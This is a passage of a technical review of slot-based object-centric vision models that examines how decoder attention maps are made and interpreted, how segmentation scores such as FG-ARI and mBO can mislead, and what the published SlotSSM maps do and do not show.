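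SPOT's maps need more careful interpretation than those of Jiang and colleagues, whose queries start from positions alone, because SPOT's decoder receives the true features of the preceding patches, even at test time. If the previous patch shows part of a dog, its features may match the key of the dog's slot and raise that slot's weight at the next patch. Some of the map's accuracy could then come from these features rather than from information in the slots about the dog's shape.

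The slots also matter more at some positions than at others. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues used gradients, averaged over a set of photographs, to measure how strongly the reconstruction error at each patch depended on the slots. The gradients were much larger for patches in the first row and column than for later patches, which the decoder could predict partly from earlier ones. A coloured map does not show this difference, because the weights sum to one at every position, even where the slots barely affect the result.

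The remedy was to train the decoder on nine patch orders, with one picked at random at each step, so that every part of the image sometimes came early. The gradients became more even. Averaging the maps from all nine orders at test time improved their match to the true objects only slightly, which suggests that most of the benefit came from training.

The STEVE paper also gets decoder masks another way, by freezing the trained encoder and training a new alpha-mixing decoder on its slots. On all the datasets with complex textures, the new decoder's masks followed objects through the videos better than the masks of earlier video models. This is good evidence that STEVE's slots contain information that a simple decoder can separate by object, but it doesn't show how STEVE's own decoder uses those slots.

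### The Slot Mixer

A broadcast decoder has to decode every slot in full at every pixel, although one slot usually explains the pixel on its own. Sajjadi, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Object Scene Representation Transformer*, designed a cheaper decoder called the Slot Mixer for a model that draws 3D scenes from new viewpoints. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the slot mixer in SlotSSM's recurrent core. For a pixel with camera ray r, the decoder computes

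x = AllocationTransformer(r; s₁, …, s_K)

wₖ = softmax over k of (query(x) · key(sₖ))

s̄ = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

colour = MLP(r, s̄)

where the MLP is a small feed-forward network. The map comes from w. The mixing step has a single head, so there are no heads to average, and it mixes the slots themselves instead of learned value vectors. The Allocation Transformer has attention weights of its own, but all it does is set w. The final network receives the slots' contents only through s̄, which makes w a much fuller record of what goes into a pixel than one layer of an ordinary Transformer decoder. A slot with a low weight can still have an indirect effect by changing how much weight the other slots get.

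Sequence models also use this decoder. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) replaces the camera rays with learned codes for 2D image positions. *Parallelized Spatiotemporal Binding* (2024) gives the Allocation Transformer three layers with four heads each. In both models, the slot map is a plot of the weights from the final mixing step.

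### One colour for very different weights

Suppose a decoder with slots A, B and C produces an image of two by two positions. The margin is the largest weight minus the second largest. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the K slots share a position:

H = −Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ / ln K

It is 0 if one slot has all the weight and 1 if all slots have equal weight.

| Position | Weights (A, B, C) | Colour | Margin | Normalised entropy |
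|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | A | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Top right | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | A | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Bottom left | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | B | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Bottom right | (0.02, 0.50, 0.48) | B | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The argmax map omits slot C, although C has almost half the weight at the bottom right. It shows a row of A above a row of B, which looks like a clean division into two objects. Both positions in the top row have the same colour, but A has most of the weight at the top left and only slightly more than B at the top right. Raising B's logit by 0.14 would change the colour at the top right, while the top left would need an increase of about 4.6.

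An argmax map should therefore appear next to the soft weights, which can be shown as one greyscale image per slot. With 11 slots this takes a lot of space, and a single image of the margin may be enough. The margin better shows whether a colour could easily have been different, while entropy is more useful for finding places where many slots contribute. The two can rank positions differently. On the right-hand side of the table, the bottom position has the smaller margin but also the lower entropy, because only two slots share it.

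### Different weights, same output

The reconstruction does not always determine even the soft weights. Suppose slots A and B both paint a pixel with a brightness of 0.9, and slot C paints it black. Weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) both give a brightness of 0.81, but the slot map assigns the pixel to A in the first case and to B in the second. In general, if two slots paint the same colour c, their joint contribution is (w_A + w_B)c, so moving weight from one to the other does not change the reconstruction. This ambiguity is most likely in plain backgrounds, which several slots can easily paint alike.

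Slots don't need identical colours for this to happen. A small change δₖ in each slot's weight leaves the pixel as it was if the changes add up to zero and cancel out in red, green and blue:

Σₖ δₖ = 0 and Σₖ δₖ cₖ = 0

With OC-SlotSSM's 11 slots, these four conditions leave at least seven independent ways to shift the weights without changing a given pixel. In practice, the decoder cannot choose the weights freely, because one small network produces the logits for the whole image. That constraint probably does much to keep regions whole, while the reconstruction error at a single pixel does little. Models that reconstruct long feature vectors have fewer ways to shift the weights without changing the output. On everyday photographs, DINOSAUR predicts several hundred numbers per patch with only seven slots, so the conditions usually rule out any shift unless some slots predict nearly the same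 features.

Cross-attention has a similar ambiguity, in which value vectors take the place of colours. The output of one head at position i is

yᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ vₖ

where vₖ is the value vector of slot k. The weights affect the rest of the decoder only through this sum. The value vectors are affinely dependent if some numbers δₖ, not all zero, satisfy Σₖ δₖ = 0 and Σₖ δₖ vₖ = 0. Adding any multiple of δ to the weights then gives the same output, as long as no weight becomes negative.

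For example, let the values be (0, 0) for slot A, (1, 1) for B and (2, 2) for C. B's value lies halfway between the others, so δ = (1, −2, 1) meets both conditions. Weights of (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) give an output of (0.9, 0.9). Adding 0.35δ changes the weights to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), which give the same output. The slot map would show the position in B's colour with the first weights and in A's with the second, although the difference could not affect anything later in the decoder.

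When there are few slots and the value vectors are long, those vectors need not be exactly dependent. Dependence becomes a practical concern when several slots hold nearly the same content, or when the learned value map discards the differences between them. The Slot Mixer avoids the second problem because its values are the slots themselves, but its final network may still turn different mixtures into the same colour.

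A trained model computes one set of weights for each frame, so neither ambiguity makes its map random. But two training runs could reconstruct a video equally well and divide it differently, so a low reconstruction error isn't evidence that a particular map is right.

### Slot information that reaches a position by another route

A Transformer decoder also has routes from slots to pixels that the displayed weights don't show. For example, suppose a two-layer decoder has one position on a left-hand ball and another on a right-hand ball. In both layers, the weights on slots A and B are 0.9 and 0.1 at the left-hand position, and 0.1 and 0.9 at the right-hand position. As is usual in Transformers, each step adds its result to what the position already holds. This example ignores the learned maps to make it easier to track where the content comes from.

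After the first layer, the right-hand position holds 0.1 parts of A and 0.9 parts of B. The second layer starts with self-attention, which mixes content between positions. If the right-hand position gives half its attention to the left-hand one and half to itself, it gains 0.5 parts of each slot and now holds 0.6 of A and 1.4 of B. The second cross-attention raises these to 0.7 and 2.3. Slot A has now supplied 23% of the slot content at this position, but the map shows a weight of 10% because it leaves out the content that came through the left-hand position. Averaging the maps of the two layers would not help, because both show 10%.

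In a real decoder, the learned maps can strengthen this content or filter it out, so the size of the effect has to be measured. One option is to compute how much each pixel changes when each slot changes, which accounts for every route from slot to pixel.

A comparison by Sajjadi and colleagues suggests that these routes can matter. They trained their model with the Slot Mixer and with a full Transformer decoder on crowded scenes of 16 to 32 objects. The Transformer decoder produced slightly more accurate images, but its foreground adjusted Rand index was only 0.330, against 0.812 for the Slot Mixer (1 is a perfect match). They attribute the lower score to the Transformer combining information from all slots, which makes it less necessary to keep objects in separate slots. The score alone can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the slots are better separated than the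 Transformer's map suggests.

On scenes with three to six simple shapes, the Transformer decoder scored 0.983 and the Slot Mixer 0.976, so a stacked decoder doesn't always degrade the map. The bouncing-ball videos of Jiang and colleagues are closer to these simple scenes than to the crowded ones.

### What to report with a map

A reader can interpret or reproduce a decoder map only if its authors say how they made it. At a minimum, they should state:

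- The layer, and why they chose it. If they compared layers by their match to true objects, they should show the other layers too.
- The treatment of heads, including whether they averaged weights or scores. If the heads disagree, separate maps are more informative than an average.
- The resolution at which the decoder produced the weights, and whether enlargement came before or after the argmax. Jia and colleagues suspect that coarse tokens are the reason why their Transformer version sometimes segmented synthetic scenes less well than their alpha-mixing version.
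- The random seed behind each picture, with maps from several training runs. A paper that shows only one run can easily miss a failure like the stripes that Locatello and colleagues found in one of theirs.
- How they selected the examples. A rule fixed in advance, such as the first ten test videos, is better than a choice made after looking at the maps. For video, the frames should be consecutive or evenly spaced, since a few chosen frames can leave out the moment when two slots swap objects.

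A paper that shows slot maps from an autoregressive decoder should also state the order of the patches and whether the decoder received the true preceding patches or its own predictions.

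## Scoring a slot map and recognising failed divisions

Slot numbers are arbitrary and the left-hand ball could be in any slot, so a score has to compare how the model's slots divide the positions with how the true object outlines divide them. The outlines come from the rendering program for synthetic scenes and from human annotators for photographs. Researchers mostly use four scores, none of which detects every kind of failure. FG-ARI, for example, can be perfect even when the model has put the whole image in a single slot.

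### Four scores on eight patches

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of positions. Let N be the number of all pairs, T the number of pairs within one object, P the number within one slot, and S the number within both one object and one slot. If someone shuffled the slot labels at random, S would come to E = TP/N on average. The score is

ARI = (S − E) / (½(T + P) − E)

which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance. It can be slightly negative. FG-ARI, the foreground version, is the same calculation after removing every background position.

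The other two scores use intersection-over-union (IoU), the number of positions that an object and a slot's region share, divided by the number that belong to either. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes each object's highest IoU with any slot and averages the results. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) averages IoU after pairing slots with objects one to one, so a slot cannot count for two objects. In the examples here, an object left without a slot counts as zero.

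Suppose an image has eight patches, four on each of two objects. Slot A covers the whole of one object, while slots B and C cover two patches each of the other. Then

N = 8 × 7 / 2 = 28

T = 6 + 6 = 12

P = 6 + 1 + 1 = 8

S = 8, because every pair within a slot is also within an object

E = 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.43

ARI = (8 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43) = 0.70

Slot A matches its object perfectly, and the best slot for the other object covers two of that object's four patches, so the mBO is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

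ARI stays the same if the objects and the slots trade places. With three objects of four, two and two patches, a model that merged the two small ones would also score 0.70. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, therefore propose two companion scores:

precision = (S − E) / (P − E)

recall = (S − E) / (T − E)

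Precision falls when a slot merges objects, recall falls when an object is split, and ARI is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Division | ARI | Precision | Recall | mIoU | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two objects split evenly | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two small objects of three merged | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Two objects, both in one slot | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 0.50 |
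| Two objects, each half in slot A and half in slot B | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last two rows show a weakness of mBO. A model that separates nothing still scores 0.50, because one big region overlaps fairly well with each of two big objects.

### How FG-ARI misleads

FG-ARI excludes the background because a correctly segmented background can make the ARI high even when the model fails to separate the objects. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are background and two objects cover ten patches each. A model that gets the background right but merges the two objects has an ARI of 0.95 and an FG-ARI of 0.

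The score is a poor measure when an image has only one labelled object, because it can only be 0 or 1. Every pair of foreground positions is within that object, so T = N and E = P. S also equals P, so the numerator is zero. If the model has split the object at all, even by one stray patch in a hundred, the score is 0. If one slot covers the whole object, the denominator is also zero, and scoring programs conventionally return 1.

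Kakogeorgiou and colleagues reported this problem in the supplement to SPOT. When they put every pixel of each image in Pascal, a set of everyday photographs, into one slot, they got an FG-ARI of 49.9 out of 100, the highest in their comparison. SPOT itself got 19.9. A single slot scores 0 on any image with two or more objects, so the result implies that about half of the test images have just one. On mBO, SPOT did better, as one would hope, scoring 48.3 against 19.1 for the single slot. The problem with FG-ARI persists with better models. In *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance*, a December 2025 comparison on the same photographs, the best method reached 25.6, about half the single slot's score.

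FG-ARI also doesn't measure where an object's region ends. If a slot covers all four patches of an object and four patches of the background around it, the object's IoU drops to 0.5 but FG-ARI stays at 1. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls this bleeding and shows examples in which ARI and mIoU fall but FG-ARI does not.

FG-ARI can be higher for the worse map even on COCO, whose photographs contain at least two objects and often dozens. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues compared SPOT's usual Transformer decoder with an alpha-mixing one. The alpha-mixing version had a higher FG-ARI, 42.5 against 37.8, but lower mBO and mIoU, and its maps visibly cut a bear, a horse and a dog into pieces. They conclude that researchers should rely more on mBO and mIoU.

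I would not drop FG-ARI for scenes with many objects, where it measures separation more directly than the other scores do.

ARI and mBO are sensitive to different failures. Splitting the background into pieces lowers ARI but doesn't change mBO, which is computed only over the true objects. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) points out that all pixel-counting scores in the ARI family also favour large objects. The paper's main score counts whole objects with equal weight and treats every spurious background segment as a false positive. Tran and colleagues simulated several failures and advise reading all four scores together. The advice is sound, although they list an ARI of 0.857 for a map with a single slot, where the formula gives 0.

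The same change to a model can raise some scores and lower others. In *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026), a new training method raised ARI, mBO and mIoU on three of six datasets and lowered FG-ARI on the same three. The effect also varied widely with the random seed. On MOVi-C, a set of synthetic videos with realistic objects, the method raised ARI by 16 points with one seed and lowered it by 17 and 18 points with two others. One score from one run could therefore have suggested either that the method helped or that it hurt.

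### Collapse

A collapsed model produces a map in one colour. Jiang and colleagues trained SAVi for comparison with OC-SlotSSM and report that SAVi tended to end up with one slot representing the entire scene if training went on long enough. The collapse did not show in the validation loss, so they inspected the results by hand and stopped training early. OC-SlotSSM did not collapse.

They don't explain the cause, but the loss can miss a failed division because it compares pixels, and one slot with enough capacity may reproduce a simple frame as well as ten slots do. Stopping training by hand probably helped SAVi, so it doesn't cast doubt on OC-SlotSSM's lead. But it makes the comparison hard to repeat, because nobody else can apply the same judgement.

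To apply a written rule for detecting collapse, a researcher can record at each checkpoint the share of positions that the largest slot wins and its average weight there. If the share climbs well above the background's true share of the image, the model is collapsing. The average weight shows whether the slot dominates those positions or leads only narrowly.

Changing the image encoder during training is also risky. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found that fine-tuning SPOT's pretrained encoder on COCO led to collapse. Learned starting slots, with a matching change to the training procedure, prevented the collapse, but mBO was only 30.7 and varied noticeably between seeds. A second training stage, in which the model learned from an earlier version's maps, raised mBO to 34.7 and nearly removed the variation.

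### Redundant slots

If two slots hold the same object, the argmax map may show one clean region when the same slot has the higher attention throughout, or speckles when the slot with the higher attention changes from place to place. The same shape appears in both slots' soft maps.

Weak competition between slots is a likely cause of redundancy, as is an input like overlapping sounds. One can check for redundancy by comparing both the vectors and the soft maps of each pair of slots. Both comparisons are necessary because two identical white balls, for example, may have similar vectors but need separate slots, and their maps will lie in different places.

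### Split objects and the number of slots

In an over-fragmented map, one object has several colours. Sometimes the borders follow real parts, such as a horse's head and legs, and sometimes they cut across the object for no visible reason. Precision stays high but recall falls. Moon and Heo describe over-fragmentation as the main difficulty of MOVi-C.

When a division fails, the number of slots is usually the suspected cause. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 225 combinations of training and test slot counts on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric shapes, with three seeds for each. About 11 slots are enough for its scenes. Models trained with many more had high precision and poor recall, so they were splitting objects. Models trained with far too few did badly on both, so they were merging some objects and splitting others. Choosing a better number at test time did not fix either kind of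 model.

The number of slots mattered less at test time. A model trained with about the right number lost little when given extra slots, but it got worse with fewer. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* has a similar result for a model trained with seven slots on YouTube videos and tested with one to twelve. For models that draw their starting slots at random, it is therefore reasonable to train on scenes with a known maximum number of objects and add slots later for more crowded scenes.

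This still gives every image the same number of slots, whether it shows two objects or nine. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the number vary. The model first runs ordinary Slot Attention, then matches each slot to the nearest of 512 stored prototypes, which are vectors learned from slots across the whole dataset. If several slots match the same prototype, the model keeps one and masks the rest. The surviving prototypes become the starting slots for a second round of attention.

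On COCO, with everything else equal, MetaSlot scored higher than Slot Attention, raising FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3 and mBO from 27.7 to 29.5. Without the masking step, FG-ARI was 38.2, so removing duplicates seems to account for the gain. On YouTube videos, adding MetaSlot to an existing model raised FG-ARI from 49.0 to 67.3, but mBO only from 30.8 to 33.7. FG-ARI depends far more on keeping an object whole than on outlining it accurately, so the smaller mBO gain is a useful check on the FG-ARI result. In the one clear loss, with a diffusion decoder on textured synthetic scenes, FG-ARI fell from 82.7 to 77.6.

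Many prototypes correspond to a kind of object, such as keyboards or umbrellas, so two keyboards in one picture could match the same prototype. The model would then discard one of their slots as a duplicate. The bouncing balls would be a hard test because they all look alike.

### Division by position

Some models divide the image into blocks or stripes with little regard for its content. Zimmermann and colleagues list this as something a model might do when it has more slots than it needs. It also happens when the training signal is too weak to favour objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* describes models that produced striped maps when trained to reconstruct the pixels of everyday photographs, even though they started from a strong pretrained image network. Reconstructing that network's features instead gave regions that followed objects.

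A single map can hide this failure, because a block in the middle of a photograph often covers much of an object. Averaging exposes it. With wₖᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ for the weight of slot k at position i in image n, the average over M images is

w̄ₖᵢ = (1/M) Σₙ wₖᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

If slot 3 covers the lower left quarter of every image, its map averaged over the images is 1 in that quarter and 0 elsewhere. If it instead follows a ball that fills 5% of the frame and is equally likely to be anywhere, the average is about 0.05 everywhere.

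If the starting slots are drawn at random, averaging blurs even a rigid grid, because slot 3 may cover a different region in each image. The researcher should then use the same starting vectors for every image, or compute the ARI between the maps of unrelated images, which should be near zero unless the layout repeats. Photographs also tend to have sky at the top and the subject near the centre, so even a good model's average won't be flat, and the averages of the true outlines are a fairer standard than a uniform grey. The researcher can also shift the image and rerun the whole model to check that the regions move with the objects.

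A fixed grid makes a good baseline for the scores. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues cut every image into as many blocks as the models had slots:

| Dataset | FG-ARI, grid | FG-ARI, Slot Attention | mBO, grid | mBO, Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 42.7 | 43.8 | 19.5 | 26.2 |
| MOVi-E | 41.9 | 45.0 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 |

An FG-ARI of 43.8 on MOVi-C is weak evidence of even partial success, because a grid gets 42.7. On COCO, Slot Attention does no better than the grid on FG-ARI and barely better on mBO.

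### Identity switches between frames

In a video, each frame of a slot map can look right even when the slots swap objects between frames. Suppose two objects, each covering four patches per frame, appear in two frames, and their slots swap between the frames. The map gets a perfect score if each frame is scored separately, but if all 16 patches are scored together, its ARI is −0.07 and each object's best IoU is 4/12, or 0.33. A paper should therefore say whether it scored frames separately or together. *SlotMatch* (2025) reports both scores.

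Two scores from object tracking measure this more directly. IDF1 pairs each slot with one object for the whole video and measures how many detections fit that pairing. It would be 0.5 in the example. HOTA combines the accuracy of the regions in each frame with the consistency of their links over time.

Hidden objects are a common cause of switches, because their slots keep taking in content from whatever is visible. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak and reappears in another slot.

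Their remedy, Temporal Slot Activation, gives each slot an activation α between 0 and 1 at each frame. With s̃ₜ for the slot's proposed new content, the update is

sₜ = α s̃ₜ + (1 − α) sₜ₋₁

If α is 0.05, a stored value of 0.8 and a proposed value of 0.2 give 0.77, so the slot keeps nearly all of its old content. The decoder also multiplies the slot's share by α before normalising, so this slot would get about 5% of the weight, instead of half, alongside one fully active slot with the same score. The model learns α without visibility labels, using the reconstruction loss, a loss that rewards consistent slots over time, and penalties on high and on intermediate activations.

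The table compares the new method's result on each score with the best earlier result. OVIS is a collection of long, crowded videos with heavy occlusion.

| Videos | FG-ARI | mBO | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 69.0 → 75.1 | 31.7 → 29.9 | 33.9 → 34.9 |
| YouTube-VIS HQ | 63.0 → 76.3 | 39.4 → 54.2 | 23.8 → 44.3 |
| OVIS | 34.4 → 61.2 | 19.7 → 34.0 | 8.1 → 36.2 |

Surviving occlusion probably doesn't fully explain the large gains on real videos, because HOTA also rose from 7.2 to 36.6 for OVIS objects that never disappeared. Switching off slots that the scene doesn't need may explain much of the improvement, since it leaves fewer slots to split objects. The number of slots available is still fixed in advance. In a test with one seed, adding the decoder change to the update rule raised HOTA from 21.2 to 39.4 but left FG-ARI almost unchanged, which is a good reason to report a tracking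 score.

In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) instead blame the decoder. If a decoder receives only slots, the slots have to record where each object is. When Sabri and colleagues tried to decode a shifted version of a frame from the original frame's slots, such decoders drew the objects in their old places. A slot that records an object's location can still follow that object faithfully, so this problem differs from division by position.

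Their own decoder, like SPOT's, also receives the true features of the preceding patches. When it kept using the slots from the first frame, mBO fell by only 1.4% over 36 frames, compared with 19.5% for an alpha-mixing decoder and 14.7% for the Slot Mixer. The model, trained only on still images, reached an ARI of 86.6 and an mBO of 62.8 on YouTube videos when slots were refreshed at each frame. The best earlier method reached 46.8 and 41.5.

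A controlled comparison supports their explanation. When they replaced the preceding features with plain position codes, ARI dropped to 45.8 and mBO to 40.0, which also shows how much the maps' accuracy depends on those features and not on the slots alone. Sabri and colleagues also attribute the high ARI partly to the model using fewer slots, which splits the background into fewer pieces. On the two synthetic datasets, FG-ARI was slightly below the best earlier result. The method has trouble telling identical objects apart, so three white balls might well swap colours in the maps after a collision.

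## What published decoder maps show in sequence models

Jiang and colleagues published decoder maps in which the slots of the plain version of SlotSSM appear to specialise in different objects. Such specialisation is usually explained by competition between slots in the encoder, which this version lacks. They take the maps as a sign that the model's design leads it to learn the structure of its data. The maps are reasonable evidence that a slot model can divide simple scenes by object without competitive attention, but much weaker evidence about which part of the design was responsible or whether the division improved the model's predictions.

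### The tasks

In the first task, a plain SlotSSM with six slots predicts videos of white balls with random positions, velocities and masses. During training on 20-frame videos, it always receives the true earlier frames. In the test, it gets 10 real frames and generates the next 20 from its own predictions, so early mistakes carry over into later frames.

The second task, Blinking Color Balls, tests long memory. In each context frame, one randomly chosen ball takes one of five colours while the others stay white. The model must then draw a final frame in which every ball has the colour it took first or, in another version of the task, the colour it took most often. A ball that turned red once and then blue twice should be red in the first version and blue in the second. To lengthen the sequence, Jiang and colleagues cut each context frame into 16, 64 or 256 patches and feed these to the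 model one at a time, so five context frames become 80, 320 or 1,280 inputs, and ten become 160, 640 or 2,560.

OC-SlotSSM, the version with competitive attention, learns to reconstruct MOVi-A and MOVi-B, two sets of synthetic 3D videos with up to ten moving objects. MOVi-B has multicoloured backgrounds and more kinds of objects. On CATER, both versions must predict which cell of a six-by-six grid contains a small golden object, the "snitch", after a 300-frame video in which larger objects can cover it. OC-SlotSSM also estimates each pixel's depth, or distance from the camera, in TikTok dance clips, first-person videos and driving videos from Waymo.

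Only some of these experiments come with slot maps, and only one comes with scores for them.

| Task | Version | Image decoder | Slot maps shown | Slot maps scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Plain | Transformer | Yes | No |
| Blinking Color Balls | Plain | Transformer | Yes | No |
| MOVi-A and MOVi-B | OC-SlotSSM | Alpha mixing | Yes | Yes |
| CATER, no pre-training | Both | None | No | No |
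| CATER, with pre-training | Both | Alpha mixing | No | No |
| Depth on real video | OC-SlotSSM | Alpha mixing | Yes | No |

### What the maps show

Jiang and colleagues coloured each position in the ball and MOVi frames by its highest-weighted slot. They report that each slot tends to specialise in "a specific object or a coherent part of the scene".

The ball maps are more surprising, because ordinary attention lets several slots attend to the same ball. If the maps are typical, training separated the slots without any rule that forced them apart. This is more striking on Blinking Color Balls, where the encoder receives one patch at a time instead of a whole frame, so any division of the balls among slots has to build up over many inputs.

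It is hard to judge how typical the maps are. The researchers give no scores for the ball maps, although FG-ARI would have been easy to compute from the ball positions in the program that generates the videos. They show no matching maps from the other models in the comparison and no maps from repeated training runs. The performance results also lack error bars, which the researchers attribute to the cost of training each model several times.

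The MOVi maps have firmer support. OC-SlotSSM had higher FG-ARI and mIoU than SAVi on both datasets, and its maps split fewer objects. Jiang and colleagues also used masks to match each object to a slot, then trained small networks to read the object's properties, such as shape and position, from that slot. OC-SlotSSM did better than SAVi on most of these measures too. The two results aren't independent, since a poor mask can match an object to the wrong slot and make its properties look missing. More importantly, OC-SlotSSM has competitive attention, so we can't tell from its scores whether slots specialise without it.

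In the depth maps, the colours mark the slot that the decoder used to predict each position. Jiang and colleagues write that a division of the scene emerged during training, and that SAVi++, an extension of SAVi, did not show it to the same degree. They give no score for either model. As they say, nobody supplied object outlines, but depth is an unusually helpful target. A dancer's outline is usually also a sharp step in depth, so slots that each covered a range of depths would produce much the same picture as slots that each covered an object. A scene with two people standing side by side at the same distance would be a better test.

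Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024) also edited the TikTok maps on the *SlotSSMs* project page. To their credit, they disclose in a note there that they recoloured two background slots grey because it looked better. The edit is harmless in an illustration, but it hides the fact that at least two slots shared the background, which a reader would want to know when judging how the model divides a scene.

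### Objects or positions

A map of a few balls on an empty background can look object-centred even if the slots have nothing to do with objects. Suppose each of six slots always covers the same sixth of the window, and three balls are at random positions. Ignoring balls that lie across a border, the chance that all three are in different regions is

(5/6) × (4/6) ≈ 0.56

so more than half of all frames would show three balls in three colours. A map of the full frame would reveal the blocks in the background. A picture that coloured only the balls would not.

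Position is a serious rival explanation for plain SlotSSM, because its encoder reads each frame with the same learned queries and has no access to earlier frames. Suppose two identical-looking balls swap places between frame 1 and frame 15. The two frames look the same, so the encoder assigns the slots in the same way. If slot 1 represented the left-hand ball in frame 1, it will represent the left-hand ball in frame 15, although this is now the other ball. Slot 1 can stay with its original ball only if later parts of the network move that ball's information into it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing each frame separately can be suboptimal, and they included the slot mixer partly to correct such mistakes.

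A map of consecutive frames would show whether this correction happens. The slots are tracking individual balls if the colours follow the balls as they swap positions, and tracking positions if the colours stay on the left and right. The task is easier for OC-SlotSSM because earlier frames influence the queries in its later layers.

The results on Blinking Color Balls give some indirect evidence. A model can't predict the final colours correctly unless it keeps each ball's colour history linked to that ball as it moves, and SlotSSM predicted them well. However, the history need not all be in one slot. In an example with 80 inputs, RIMs, an older recurrent network with separate modules, put the balls in the right places but made them all white. A decoder map of that output could still have given every ball its own slot, so a clean map might not show whether a model has tracked the colours.

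Position-based division also occurs in recent video models. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares slot encoders for models that predict how a scene will change. One of them, VideoSAUR, divided the space into what the paper describes as Voronoi-like regions, in which each point belongs to the nearest of several centres. Information about one object was also spread across several slots. VideoSAUR has competitive attention, so competition doesn't always prevent this problem.

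### A text model whose slots follow position

The clearest example of a sparse, tidy decoder map that turned out to depend on position comes from text. In *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Slot Attention*, Behjati and Henderson (2021) wanted slots to find the meaningful parts of a sentence, such as "play" and "-ed" in "played", from its characters alone. Their model encodes sentences of fewer than 128 characters into 64 slots. The slots compete for characters, and each starts from its own learned vector plus a fixed amount of noise. A gate can then switch off any slot, and the training loss penalizes each gate that stays open. A decoder reproduces the sentence one character at a time. It has one layer with a single attention head over the slots, so there is only one table of weights to plot.

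In the resulting maps, the decoder used only a few slots for each character, and it used each slot for a short run of neighbouring characters. In "cooking", one slot covered "cook" and another "ing", which looks like a division into meaningful parts. Behjati and Henderson noticed that the maps of different sentences resembled one another, so they averaged the maps over the whole test set. In the averages, almost every slot clearly tended to cover particular positions. The borders between slots still moved to fit each sentence, so a slot seems to have held whichever unit was near its usual position.

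The length of the units also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Early in training, when the penalty on open gates was small, each slot covered two characters, and later three. Behjati and Henderson set the final penalty so that the number of open slots roughly matched the number of pieces that byte-pair encoding, a standard method for splitting text into frequent chunks, would produce. This made units of about the right length an expected result.

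To test what the slots contain, they trained a small classifier to identify the byte-pair pieces from the slot vectors. On English, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.72, against 0.17 for slots from an untrained network. With pieces from Morfessor, a tool for finding the smallest meaningful parts of words, the scores were 0.76 and 0.23. These results show that the slots hold useful information about the text, but an untrained network is an easy baseline to beat. A model that cut every sentence into equal-length pieces would have been a fairer baseline.

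A comparison on Spanish text suggests that position does much of the work:

| Starting slots | F1, byte-pair pieces | F1, Morfessor pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from one shared distribution | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Shared distribution plus a position code | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Separate learned vector for each slot | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Adding position codes gave more than half of the total improvement, although the versions also differ in how they treat noise.

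SlotSSM also has separate learned starting vectors, so its slots could become tied to fixed positions too. Training encourages this less in video than in text. The parts of a sentence come in a fixed order, so it is natural for each slot to cover its own stretch, but a ball can cross the whole window, and a slot tied to one place would keep losing it. The slots in the ball maps should therefore depend less on position, but only an average over many videos would show how much they do.

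### Which part of the model divides the scene

Even if the ball maps follow objects closely, several parts of the model could be responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SlotSSM design naturally encourages this division by object. Their evidence is that the division appeared without competitive attention. Competition is therefore unnecessary in these scenes, but any other part of the model could still explain the division.

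| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Separate memories | Maps from a model with the same encoder and decoder but one undivided memory |
| State space recurrence | Maps from a Transformer that carries several slots |
| Learned starting queries | The same model with randomly drawn starting vectors |
| Exchange between queries in the encoder | The same encoder without self-attention |
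| Transformer decoder | The same model trained with an alpha-mixing decoder |
| Simple scenes | Maps from plain SlotSSM on 3D videos |

Jiang and colleagues had already trained models for three of these comparisons. The first, which needs only maps from their "split" single-state model, is probably the most informative. If those maps also gave each ball its own slot, dividing the balls among slots would not require separate memories. Muddled maps would make the case for SlotSSM's recurrence much stronger.

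SlotTransformer allows the second comparison. It has the same slot encoder, but its slots attend to all earlier slots instead of keeping a recurrent memory. Similar maps from that model would suggest that the state space recurrence has no special role. For the last comparison, the researchers pre-trained plain SlotSSM to reconstruct CATER videos with an alpha-mixing decoder. Maps from this model would show whether slots specialise without competition in 3D scenes, where objects differ in size and often hide one another. However, these maps would come from a different decoder than the ball maps.

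The causes can also work together. For example, learned queries might start a rough division that separate memories then preserve. A single comparison could miss this, because removing one part may have little effect when the others can compensate.

### The performance results

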